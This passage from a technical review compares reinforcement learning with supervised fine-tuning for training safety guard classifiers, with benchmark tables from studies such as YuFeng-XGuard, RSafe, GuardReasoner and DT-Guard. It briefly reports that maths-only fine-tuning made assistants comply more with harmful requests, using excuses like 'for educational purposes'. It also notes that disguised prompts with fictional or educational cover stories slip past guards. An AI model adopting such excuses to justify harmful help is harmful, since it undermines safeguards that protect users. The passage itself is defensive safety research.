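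Another experiment, on visual reasoning problems, compared GRPO with fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. With the larger model, this fine-tuning averaged 53.20% and GRPO 53.12%, so GRPO's penalty on wrong rollouts had no measurable benefit. SFT on a stronger teacher's reasoning reached 53.88%, and 55.32% when restricted to medium-difficulty items.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

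In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

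Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest ones. On school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger teacher's reasoning, and found that the distilled model stayed above its base model as k grew. They conclude that RL makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, while distillation can add new ones.

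Newer work mostly supports this and explains more of the single-attempt gain. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. When the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, the RL model was right more often on problems that both could finish. Problems that only the RL model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any test set.

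*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

What RL can add may depend on the model's starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, RL still raised single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that SFT had already shown the model correct solutions, so RL had little left to discover. Guard models also usually go through SFT before RL.

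*KARL* (2026) reports evidence on the other side from an agent that searches for information over many steps. After RL training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded its base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a small number for this comparison, since in maths the base model often overtakes the RL-trained model only after tens or hundreds.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to that of Yue and colleagues. After SFT, 97.7% of an agent's search-query sequences were ones its base model had never produced for the same problem, compared with 83.9% after RL. The paper attributes this to RL shifting probability among strategies the base model already has. None of these comparisons is decisive, because pass@k only roughly measures what a model can do, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions.

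### What training erases

RL may also be worth using because it better preserves a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or tool use, using RL and SFT with many different settings for each. Across these runs, as performance on the new task improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after maths training.

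Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images.

In the small experiment, a network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even image. The SFT labels followed one arbitrary choice of digits, while RL could settle on the correct digits the network was already most likely to output, and RL caused less forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network with SFT on the correct labelling closest to its existing outputs, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. The benefit therefore comes from the targets, and SFT can get it with suitable labels.

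They also tested two features of GRPO separately: training on the model's own outputs and penalising the wrong ones. A method that used only the model's own correct outputs caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong outputs from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

The argument applies only when there are several correct outputs to choose between. This is the case when a classifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict. If it gives the verdict directly, only one output is correct, so RL can't pick a closer one.

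A guard doesn't need to keep its ability to write code, but it does need to handle slang, other languages and unfamiliar rules. SFT can also accidentally change behaviour that matters for safety. After Ren and colleagues trained models on maths alone, the models complied with more harmful requests. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3% of one model's responses, up from 6.3% before training. When the training data contained the same problems and answers but no long reasoning, the figure was 31.0%. These tests measured assistants' answers, so they don't establish that a guard would start excusing violations in the same way.

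### When checking is easier than producing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examine why training a language model on human preferences with RL usually works better in practice than fitting it to the preferences directly. In the RL version, developers first fit a reward model to the preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. The extra step can't add information, because the reward model is learned from the same preferences. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same language model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same functions and training reaches the exact optimum.

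Their preferred explanation is that judging an output is often easier than producing one. Learning to recognise a good summary is simpler than learning to write one, so the same data can yield a model that judges summaries well before it yields one that writes them well. RL then has to search only among the writing models that a simple judging model would rate highly. They tested this against several rival explanations on a summarisation task and found the most support for it.

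This explanation barely applies to a guard that only outputs a label. Deciding whether a request breaks the safety policy is already a checking task, and checking that decision is no easier than making it. The usual reward compares the guard's verdict with a stored label, so it doesn't involve a learned judge either.

Checking an answer could again be easier than producing one when a guard's output is more detailed. For example, if a guard has to find which of 100 rules a request breaks, confirming that a named rule applies should be easier than finding it. To benefit from this on new, unlabeled requests, the developer would need a reward that uses the rule's text to check whether the rule applies.

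### What carries over to safety classification

With two labels, a coin toss produces the correct label at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. Pass@k is therefore useless for verdicts, and saying that the base model "could already" classify an item means little. A guard gets one attempt, so the reliability gain that Yang found is more relevant. The gain from finishing in time should matter less for a guard that writes only a few sentences of reasoning.

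Rewards are also less trustworthy when the correct answer is a human judgment. A program can check exactly whether an equation equals 24, but a safety label can be wrong. Suppose 5% of 10,000 training labels are wrong, and a guard gives the same answer to an item every time, with the true answer on 90% of items whether or not the label is right. The guard will then always disagree with the label on 450 mislabelled items and 950 correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels make up 32% of these seemingly "hard" items, compared with 5% of the full data.

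Both GRPO and the filter that Lu and colleagues used would ignore all 1,400 items. This keeps the guard from learning the 450 bad labels, but it leaves 950 real mistakes without direct correction, and some of those may be the disguised attacks that are most important to catch.

The findings on changed rules should carry over best to guards, because a guard also receives its rules as text. If every training prompt contains the exception for films, SFT can teach the guard to pass the fake-hospital request without using the policy. The guard would then pass the same request under a school's policy that bans all discussion of explosives. The obvious remedy is to vary the policies during SFT, and Hoover and colleagues already train their guard on custom policies.

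A safety policy, however, can change in more ways than a card's value can. A new version may add an exception, narrow a definition or put one rule above another, and renaming the moves in Sokoban doesn't test any of these changes. Before concluding that RL makes a model better at handling new policies, researchers should therefore train the SFT model on policies as varied as the RL model's, with enough passes through them.

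## Measured gains from adding RL to a guard model

When developers add an RL stage to a guard model, they usually report its score before and after that stage. The difference can be attributed to the reward only if the SFT and RL models share a base model, data and output format, and the comparison includes a control model that gets the same amount of extra training as SFT instead of RL.

### How far a mismatch can move the score

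Some experiments without RL give a sense of how much each of these factors matters. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) trained guards on 1,275 difficult prompts, each with a human-written sentence about what the user wanted. Sreedhar and colleagues trained theirs on WildGuardMix, the larger dataset that WildGuardTest belongs to.

| Change, with no RL involved | Average F1 before | Average F1 after | Study |
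|---|---|---|---|
| Different base model (Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-3-12B) | 79.2% | 80.8% | Ferrao and colleagues |
| New human labels for the same prompts | 80.0% | 81.1% | Ferrao and colleagues |
| Reasoning before the label | 83.2% | 84.1% | Sreedhar and colleagues |
| 50 passes over 500 examples instead of 5 | 74.6% | 82.8% | Sreedhar and colleagues |

The two studies average over different benchmarks, so only the scores within a row are comparable. Most gains that guard developers report from RL are between one and three points. A new base model, cleaner labels or a switch to written reasoning could produce a similar gain without RL.

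The last row is the best argument for the extra-SFT control. With so few examples, ten times as many passes added 8.2 points.

### One guard, two output orders

*YuFeng-XGuard* also tested whether GRPO would improve Alibaba's guard, which gives its label in the first token. It fine-tuned a model on 2 million examples and then ran GRPO on the same examples. Larger language models had written and checked the labels, so the reward measured agreement with those models' judgments.

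The reward gave 0.5 for the right choice between safe and unsafe, another 0.5 for the right category, and −0.2 for a broken format. If the guard flagged a request for a bomb recipe as a cyberattack, for example, it would get 0.5.

The developers then tested the model before and after GRPO, each time in two output orders: label first, which gives a direct verdict, and explanation first, which gives a reasoned one. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

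| Test group | Direct, SFT | Direct, SFT + GRPO | Reasoned, SFT | Reasoned, SFT + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.54 | 79.75 | 78.39 | 79.84 |
| Responses | 80.63 | 80.58 | 78.34 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 76.46 | 74.19 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.51 | 78.21 | 76.42 | 78.55 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 93.66 | 93.79 | 92.47 | 94.09 |
| Responses to jailbreaks | 83.79 | 83.86 | 82.10 | 83.55 |
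| Safe-completion prompts | 89.32 | 89.91 | 88.58 | 90.53 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.87 | 54.93 | 53.17 | 54.76 |
| Average | 79.32 | 79.69 | 77.96 | 80.19 |

The safe-completion tests measure whether a guard lets constructive answers through. GRPO raised the average score by 0.4 points for direct verdicts and 2.2 points for reasoned ones. Reasoned verdicts improved in every group, while direct verdicts got slightly worse in two.

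More than half of the 2.2-point gain offset a weakness in the SFT model, which lost 1.4 points on average when it had to explain before giving a verdict. A developer choosing between the two methods would compare the RL model's reasoned verdicts with the SFT model's direct ones, where the RL model leads by 0.9 points. Its lead is 3.1 points on multilingual prompts and at most 1.3 in any other group, and it scores slightly lower than the SFT model on responses to jailbreaks.

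The developers conclude that the SFT model could not make good use of its own explanations until GRPO taught it to. A simpler possibility is that GRPO helped mostly by giving the model practice at writing the explanation before the label. The SFT model did badly in that order and may never have practised it, because the SFT recipe puts the label first. SFT on the same texts with the explanation first would separate the two effects, but the developers report no such model. The half of the experiment with reasoning therefore holds the base model and data constant, but probably not the output format.

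The scores for direct verdicts fit the prediction from the training formulas that RL should add almost nothing to a bare label, but they are weaker support than they appear. Each GRPO rollout contained both an explanation and a label, and the stated aim was to let the model find better reasoning, which suggests that the explanation came first. If so, RL was not applied to direct verdicts, and their scores measure how much RL on reasoned verdicts carries over to them.

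The developers left RL out of the released model because they wanted a fast verdict from the first token, where GRPO had helped little. They used SFT on the full dataset instead. The released 8-billion-parameter model averages 82.8% on prompts and 85.7% on responses, 4 to 5 points above the SFT model in the experiment. The paper doesn't establish how much of that difference comes from the extra data.

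### Rewarding the label or imitating a teacher

Ferrao and colleagues compared more training methods on one small dataset. They built it from WildGuardMix prompts that a set of classifiers rated 35–65% likely to be harmful. Six students then described the intent of each prompt in one sentence and labelled the prompt. For the film request, an annotator might have written "get ideas for staging an explosion in a film".

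The SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B learned to write one sentence stating the intent and then the label, with no other reasoning. On two validation sets, SFT on the intent and label scored 75.0%, compared with 66.8% for SFT on the label alone.

The GRPO versions started from the same base model, without an SFT stage, and wrote out their reasoning before the intent and label. One received a reward for the right label in the right format. The other also received a reward for stating the intent correctly. Ferrao and colleagues chose every method's checkpoint with the same two validation sets, which removes one common source of unfairness. These are the F1 scores on the test sets, in percent:

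| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT | GRPO, label reward | GRPO, label and intent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 76.2 | 85.6 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 95.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| ToxicChat | 51.6 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 76.1 | 72.8 | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| Average | 74.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 83.6 |

Training with the label reward beat SFT by 2.6 points on average. It raised scores on four benchmarks and lowered the XSTest score by 0.4 points. It also used less human input because, unlike SFT, it did not train the model on the written intents.

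But the comparison is also between a model that reasons and one that doesn't. The SFT model wrote about 18 tokens per prompt, while the GRPO model with both rewards wrote about 194. A fairer comparison would be between GRPO and a model that learned to reason by imitation. The main results include one such model, which scored 82.2%, but its base model was Gemma-3-12B, on which SFT without reasoning already reached 80.8%.

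The paper's speed measurements include a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had an average F1 of 82.0%. GRPO with the label reward did no better, at 81.8%, using the same base model and writing reasoning of broadly similar length. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need a larger model to write the reasoning.

The OpenAI Moderation scores support the same conclusion. The label reward beat SFT by 7.0 points on that test, its largest gain on any benchmark. SFT scored 3.3 points lower than the untrained model, so nearly half of the gap came from SFT making the model worse. Sreedhar and colleagues got almost the same improvement without RL on the same base model and benchmark. Their label-only model scored 72.4%, and their model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 79.3%.

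Written reasoning didn't help on every benchmark in these experiments. F1 rose from 87.9% to 93.8% on XSTest responses but fell from 81.2% to 77.0% on Aegis 2.0 responses, which is why the average gain was only 0.9 points. With a smaller base model, Gemma-3-4B, the average gain was 2.3 points. The length of the reasoning made little difference on these benchmarks. A model trained on one-sentence summaries averaged 84.1%, the same as the model trained on full texts of about 15 sentences.

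Imitating reasoning can also improve direct verdicts. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model with reasoning in half of its examples and only labels in the other half. When asked for a label immediately, this model averaged 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for the model trained only on labels. This 1.5-point gain is about four times what GRPO added to YuFeng-XGuard's direct verdicts. With Gemma-3-4B, including reasoning in half of the examples added 0.9 points.

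### Rewarding the stated intent

The highest average in the study by Ferrao and colleagues came from rewarding more than the label. Their full reward multiplies four scores:

reward = format × label × length × intent

The label score is 1 or 0, so a wrong label makes the whole reward 0. The length score halves the reward if the guard's stated intent is much longer or shorter than the annotator's. For the intent score, another language model, Gemma-3-27B, compares the two and gives 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a decent one and 0.1 for a bad one.

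Suppose all eight rollouts for the film request end in "safe", but two state the intent as "find out how to blow up a hospital". Under the label reward, all eight get 1, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Under the full reward, the two misreadings get 0.1 and the others can get 1, so the update favours the rollouts that stated the intent correctly. The intent score therefore provides a training signal on prompts that the guard already labels correctly, and it penalizes some correct labels reached through a misreading.

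Adding the length and intent scores to the reward raised average F1 from 81.8% to 83.6%. F1 rose by 5.8 points on ToxicChat and 5.4 on XSTest, but fell by 2.5 on Aegis 2.0 and 0.8 on WildGuardTest. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both models had the same base, prompts, output format and training settings. However, it compares two rewards, so it doesn't directly measure what RL adds beyond imitation.

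The full reward also uses human intents and a larger model's judgment, which the label reward lacks. Human intents help imitation too. When Ferrao and colleagues added them to the distillation of Gemma-3-12B, average F1 rose from 81.1% to 82.2%. Part of the full reward's 1.8-point gain may therefore come from the human intents, which a developer could also use without RL.

DPO helped less than the headline scores suggest. Ferrao and colleagues started from the SFT model and paired each human annotation with a wrong one that the model had generated. In one version, the rejected intents led to the wrong label. In the other, the label was right but the intent misdescribed the user's goal. The reported models scored 81.2% and 80.9%, compared with 79.2% for the SFT model. However, each had the best validation score among ten models, and the averages for each set of ten were 79.5% and 78.6%.

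Ferrao and colleagues also read through the SFT model's mistakes to see what the other methods had changed. When describing the intent of disguised harmful prompts, the SFT model often repeated the cover story, using words such as "fictional" or "educational", and then labelled the prompt safe. On ToxicChat, it often described a harmless request correctly and still flagged it. For example, the SFT and GRPO models described the intent of "Are you allowed to tell me instructions about illegal activities?" in nearly the same words, but only the SFT model labelled it harmful.

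GRPO corrected 71 of these false alarms on ToxicChat. In six of them, the two models' intents shared more than half of their words, but the model had changed how it got from the intent to the label. Rewarding the verdict should teach this kind of change, which imitation teaches only indirectly. The analysis covers only prompts that the SFT model got wrong, so it leaves out any new mistakes that GRPO introduced.

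### RL on a guard that already reasons

If imitation can teach a guard to reason, RL has to improve on that to be worth adding. Sreedhar and colleagues trained guards with GRPO, varying the learning rate, the randomness of sampling, the KL penalty, the number of rollouts, and the reward's penalties for false alarms and missed violations. All their GRPO models scored below the models that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, often because they caught fewer violations.

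The best attempt started from a guard that had imitated reasoning on 5,000 examples. GRPO then trained it on examples that an earlier guard had labelled correctly in only some of its tries. Its score on JailbreakBench responses rose by 1%, but its scores on every other task fell by 1–2%, and its average fell by 1.1%.

In the same study, Sreedhar and colleagues ran something close to the extra-SFT control. They added extra copies of the difficult examples to the original training set and ran a second round of SFT. This raised average F1 slightly, from 84.1% to 84.8%, whereas GRPO hurt performance. The comparison is imperfect because the second SFT round also repeated the easier examples.

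*RePolicy* reports a better result for an agent guard that picks a policy from a library, reads it, and then writes a rationale and a label. Imitation (SFT) raised the average F1 of the 4-billion-parameter base model from 58.47% to 86.95%, and RL with GRPO raised it to 88.15%. The SFT and RL models share a base model and an output format, but no control model had extra SFT instead of RL.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After GRPO | Change |
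|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 97.71% | 99.40% | +1.69 |
| R-Judge | 77.61% | 82.17% | +4.56 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.20% | 62.79% | −9.41 |
| ASSEBench | 82.81% | 88.11% | +5.30 |
| HINTBench | 94.10% | 97.23% | +3.13 |
| AgentHazard | 97.25% | 99.20% | +1.95 |

GRPO's average gain of 1.2 points combines an average gain of 3.3 points on five benchmarks with a loss of 9.4 on the sixth, OpenAgentSafety. A developer whose agents work in settings like those of OpenAgentSafety would do better with the SFT model. The AgentHazard gain should also be read with some caution, because that test contains only unsafe cases, so a guard that flags more of everything will do well on it.

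Different rewards may help explain why RL worked for RePolicy and not for Sreedhar and colleagues. RePolicy's reward also scored whether the guard had picked the right policy, so attempts with the same label could still earn different rewards. Sreedhar and colleagues rewarded only a correct label. They had found that their guard labelled 85% of the training examples correctly in all four attempts, so this reward left it few examples to learn from. Neither study tested this explanation.

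### RL with no imitation stage

The RSafe guard by Zheng and colleagues is sometimes read as evidence that RL beats imitation, but the study contains no imitation-trained version of the model. Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about a list of safety categories and trained it with GRPO on about 10,000 labelled examples. They then compared the result with two reduced versions, "w/o rl" and "w/o reason". F1 scores are in percent:

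| Benchmark | w/o rl | w/o reason | Full RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.8 | 65.2 | 72.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.8 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Aegis | 81.9 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.0 | 84.6 | 92.1 |
| BeaverTails | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| XSTest responses | 37.4 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 71.5 | 81.8 |

The paper never defines the "w/o rl" and "w/o reason" versions. RSafe consists of a reasoning prompt and an RL stage, so "w/o rl" is presumably the untrained model with the reasoning prompt. "W/o reason" could be a model trained by RL to give direct verdicts or an untrained model that answers directly, and the table doesn't show which. If it was trained by RL, then RL did almost nothing for direct verdicts, which would fit the theory well.

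If "w/o rl" means the prompted model, RL added 12.2 points on average. XSTest responses account for 60% of the total gain, and without them the average gain is 5.8 points. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that the prompted model wrongly flagged about a fifth of XSTest responses. RL removed most of those false alarms, but any training on labelled examples might have done the same. WildGuard, which learned by imitation only, scored 93.0% on the same responses.

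The training data also came partly from the training sets of four of the six benchmarks, so the RL model could learn how those datasets label content as safe or unsafe. A model trained with SFT on the same 10,000 examples could have learned this too. On WildGuardTest, which contributed no training data, RSafe scored 77.2%, level with Llama Guard 3. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the reduced versions there, so it is unclear whether RL improved RSafe's performance on unfamiliar data.

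*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on three moderation tasks at Meta, RL on a few hundred examples, with no SFT first, often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands. This would matter a great deal in practice because expert labels are slow to collect. At Meta, trained expert reviewers produce only a few hundred labels a week, and going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes months.

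Imitation can be similarly data-efficient if the targets contain reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues got an average F1 of 84.2% with 5,000 reasoning examples, as good as with the whole training set. Even 500 examples, with 50 passes over them, gave 82.8%, just below the 83.2% from label-only SFT on the whole set. If the SFT models at Meta learned from labels alone, much of RL's data efficiency there could come from written reasoning and repeated passes. Generating the teacher's reasoning takes extra compute, but it doesn't require more expert labels.

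Liu and colleagues at Meta found that models trained only by RL increasingly ignored their instructions and wrote unstructured or off-topic reasoning. Models that had SFT first kept to the format but more often justified their verdicts with claims that the policy or the content didn't support.

### The comparisons side by side

RL's advantage shrinks as the comparison gets fairer. It is largest against a prompted model with no additional training, and smaller against an SFT model that writes little or no reasoning. Against guards that had learned to reason by imitation, RL changed average F1 by between −1.1 and +1.6 points, and the 1.6-point gain came from a reward that used human-written intents and a larger model's judgment. There is less evidence on direct verdicts, since only YuFeng-XGuard clearly measured them before and after RL.

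| Study and comparison | What was held equal | Gain for direct verdicts | Gain for reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *YuFeng-XGuard*: SFT, then GRPO | Base model and data; SFT put the label first | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| Ferrao and colleagues: GRPO with label reward against SFT | Base model, prompts and labels; SFT model wrote only an intent | Not tested | +2.6 |
| Ferrao and colleagues: GRPO with label reward against distillation | Base model and prompts; both models reasoned | Not tested | −0.2 |
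| Ferrao and colleagues: GRPO with label and intent reward against distillation | Base model and prompts; both models reasoned | Not tested | +1.6 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues: reasoning SFT, then GRPO | Base model and output format; GRPO used only difficult examples | Not tested | −1.1 |
| *RePolicy*: reasoning SFT, then GRPO | Base model and output format | Not tested | +1.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues: GRPO against prompting | Base model; no imitation-trained model | Unclear | +12.2 |

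## Starting points and hard examples

GRPO gets no training signal from an input whose rollouts all earn the same reward. How much RL adds to a guard model therefore depends on what the model can do when RL begins and which training examples the developers choose. Differences in both may explain why similar recipes helped in one study and hurt in another.

### Adding a cold start

Li and colleagues trained their guard with and without a cold start. To make the cold-start examples, they took about 80 samples from each of 19 sets of safety categories, gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash the correct answers, and asked it to explain them category by category. They removed outputs with a broken format or wrong answer and trained the guard on the remaining 1,383 for two passes. The RL stage then made one pass over about 49,000 labelled examples, with five rollouts for each.

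The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The familiar tests come from four datasets that also supplied training data, and the unfamiliar tests come from four other datasets with their own categories.

| Training | Safe or unsafe, familiar | Category, familiar | Safe or unsafe, unfamiliar | Category, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.34 | 41.95 | 86.89 | 54.46 |
| Cold start only | 81.89 | 68.37 | 90.18 | 72.63 |
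| RL only | 82.29 | 54.06 | 91.02 | 56.11 |
| Cold start, then RL | 85.68 | 78.32 | 92.84 | 79.70 |

On the familiar tests, the cold start alone added 3.6 points of safety accuracy and RL alone added 4.0. Together they added 7.3, nearly the sum of the two. But these results don't show whether RL is a better training method than imitation, because RL used about 35 times as many labelled examples as the cold start.

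Li and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on the full training set, which allows a closer comparison. On the unfamiliar tests, its safety accuracy was 91.77%, only 1.1 points below that of the RL model, which went through both stages. Its category accuracy was 62.17%, 17.5 points below the RL model's. Two datasets account for almost all of that gap. On one, T2T, the SFT model named the right category for 49.72% of items and the RL model for 90.05%.

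The SFT model was also worse at naming unfamiliar categories than the cold-start model, despite having far more data, probably because the cold-start targets contained reasoning while the full training set mostly had only labels. Part of the 17.5-point gap may come from training on written reasoning rather than from the reward. A better control would be SFT on teacher-written reasoning for all 49,000 examples, which the study didn't include.

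The benefit of the cold start is also less certain than it appears from the table. In another run, Li and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the base model and rewarded the safety label but not the category. The resulting model reached 85.50% safety accuracy on the familiar tests, almost the same as the full recipe. The "RL only" model in the table, which also had a category reward and stricter format rules, scored 3.2 points lower. So the cold start was not necessary for good safety verdicts, though it may have helped the model learn from a more complicated reward.

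The cold start may also have helped mainly by preventing one bad result. On WildGuardTest, the "RL only" model named the right category 17.54% of the time, down from 28.66% before training, even though RL rewarded correct categories. This benchmark accounts for more than half of the difference the cold start made to both safety and category accuracy on the familiar tests.

The cold start mattered less for a stronger base model. Before any training, Qwen3-8B had a category accuracy of 72.12% on the familiar items. Adding a cold start before RL raised its category accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 24.3 for Qwen2.5. On the unfamiliar tests, the two stages together raised Qwen3-8B's safety accuracy only from 92.70% to 93.11%.

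The Qwen3-8B results also suggest that a model's score after the cold start poorly predicts how well RL will work. The cold start lowered the model's safety accuracy on the familiar tests from 83.87% to 82.68%, but RL after the cold start raised it to 86.36%, compared with 84.07% for RL without the cold start.

### When imitation makes a model rigid

Ferrao and colleagues found that imitation could hinder RL. They first ran GRPO on their SFT guard, which had learned to write an intent and a label with no reasoning. The GRPO prompt required a marked block of reasoning before the intent, but the model kept omitting it, so its reward stayed close to zero for several passes through the data.

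A format habit can stall training. If a model writes the required block in only 1% of its rollouts, then with the study's 16 rollouts per prompt, 85% of groups would contain no valid output and give GRPO no signal.

The SFT model eventually recovered. With the full reward, it reached an average F1 of 82.6%, compared with 83.6% for the model that started RL without SFT. The 95% confidence interval for the latter was 82.4% to 84.7%, so the difference is too small to establish lasting harm. SFT more clearly slowed training, because the model spent time unlearning the old format.

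This result conflicts less with the GSPR result than it appears to, because Li and colleagues' cold start taught the same sequence of reasoning, label and category that RL later required, whereas Ferrao and colleagues' SFT stage taught a different format. A format mismatch also hurt performance in an experiment without RL. For DT-Guard, Liu and colleagues trained one model with reasoning in every target and then had it answer without reasoning. Its average F1 was 82.8%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without any reasoning.

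A format mismatch is probably only part of the explanation. Ferrao and colleagues also observed that the SFT model's reasoning varied little between rollouts, which can happen even when a model has learned the right format. If a model gives nearly the same argument every time, its verdicts will usually agree, and GRPO has no better alternative to reinforce. The navigation model that Chu and colleagues could not rescue with RL after too much SFT may be an extreme case of this.

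Ferrao and colleagues also tried DAPO, a method related to GRPO that drops groups with uniform rewards, which give no training signal, and samples replacements. So many groups had uniform rewards that training reached its sampling limit and stopped early. The best DAPO model still scored 82.4% but did not beat ordinary GRPO.

### Training on inconsistent answers

Developers can also look for informative examples before the second stage begins. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama models of three sizes on 127,544 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Each model had to judge whether a prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the assistant had refused.

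They then sampled several answers to each training example and kept the examples with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. For each of these, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one and trained on the pairs with DPO. They weighted the examples from 0.8 to 1.2, giving more weight to those with more incorrect answers. To find more pairs, they also sampled answers from three other models, each trained on a different part of the data. This produced 14,000 to 23,000 pairs, depending on model size.

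These are the average F1 scores across the three tasks, in percent:

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels only | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| SFT with reasoning | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Then DPO on the model's own answers | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| Then DPO on answers from all four models | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning distillation, although the 8-billion-parameter baseline in the table makes that gain look too large. A label-only model of the same size scored 78.89% when trained only on WildGuard's data, so the mixed dataset seems to have lowered the baseline's score. SFT with reasoning gained 15.9 points over the baseline in the table and 4.5 points over the WildGuard-only model.

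DPO then added 0.7 to 1.0 points. The smallest model's gain came from detecting refusals, where its F1 rose by 3.0 points. Its F1 rose by 1.3 points on harmful responses but fell by 1.4 on harmful prompts, so it made no overall progress at recognising harm. The two larger models improved on both harm tasks, by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

Even these gains may not come from the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues added the SFT loss to the DPO stage, at twice the weight of the DPO loss, to stop the model from collapsing. The final models therefore had extra imitation training as well as DPO, and the team did not include a control with the extra SFT alone.

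The choice of pairs can also move the score by a similar amount. When Ferrao and colleagues repeated their DPO training with ten sets of sampled answers, average F1 had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the type of pair. GuardReasoner's results may vary less because its dataset was much larger, but a 0.7-point gain from a single run is still weak evidence.

### Sending failures back to imitation

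DT-Guard's developers sorted their training examples by three sampled answers to each, then used consistent failures for SFT and mixed results for DPO. Their guard has 4 billion parameters and writes no reasoning in use. Here are its F1 scores after each stage, in percent:

| Test | After initial SFT | After SFT on consistent failures | After DPO on mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 72.3 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
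| XSTest prompts | 93.6 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| Sorry-Bench | 70.2 | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| S-Eval | 84.2 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| Average, 10 prompt tests | 85.9 | 86.5 | 88.6 |
| Average, 7 response tests | 86.0 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Average of the two | 86.0 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

The 0.4-point gain from SFT on consistent failures combines much larger gains and losses on individual tests. F1 rose by 11.6 points on Sorry-Bench but fell by 6.9 on XSTest and 6.3 on ToxicChat. XSTest and ToxicChat both contain many harmless prompts, so the losses could mean that the guard became quicker to flag requests, though F1 alone can't confirm that.

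DPO added another 1.4 points, but part of this gain only reversed earlier losses. Nearly half of its gain on prompts came from XSTest and ToxicChat, where scores were still lower than after the initial SFT. On S-Eval and Sorry-Bench, DPO added to earlier gains.

The larger gain from DPO doesn't establish that preference training works better than imitation, because the two stages used different examples and DPO started from a model that SFT had already changed. The missing control is SFT on the examples with mixed results. In Lu and colleagues' image experiments, SFT on items of medium difficulty matched GRPO on average, which suggests that this control could do well.

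DT-Guard also complicates the finding that RL adds little to direct verdicts. Liu and colleagues included reasoning in the DPO pairs but tested the guard without it. Its score still rose by 1.4 points, more than GRPO added to YuFeng-XGuard's direct verdicts. One possible reason is that DT-Guard names the intent and risk category before the safety label, so it does some intermediate work even without written reasoning.

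Three samples are also too few to sort the examples reliably. If the guard is right about an example 20% of the time, it will get all three samples wrong with probability 0.8³, or 51%. About half of such examples would go to SFT as consistent failures, although the guard sometimes gets them right. Likewise, about half of the examples that the guard gets right 80% of the time would count as mastered and receive no further training. With eight samples, both figures would fall to 17%.

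### One recipe, two starting points

MobileGrail, the guard for phone agents, provides more direct evidence of how the starting model affects RL. Zhang and colleagues applied the same two stages to two base models, Qwen3.5-2B and the smaller LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. They first trained the models to imitate Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments on 21,605 steps of phone use, then used GRPO with rewards based on verified violations.

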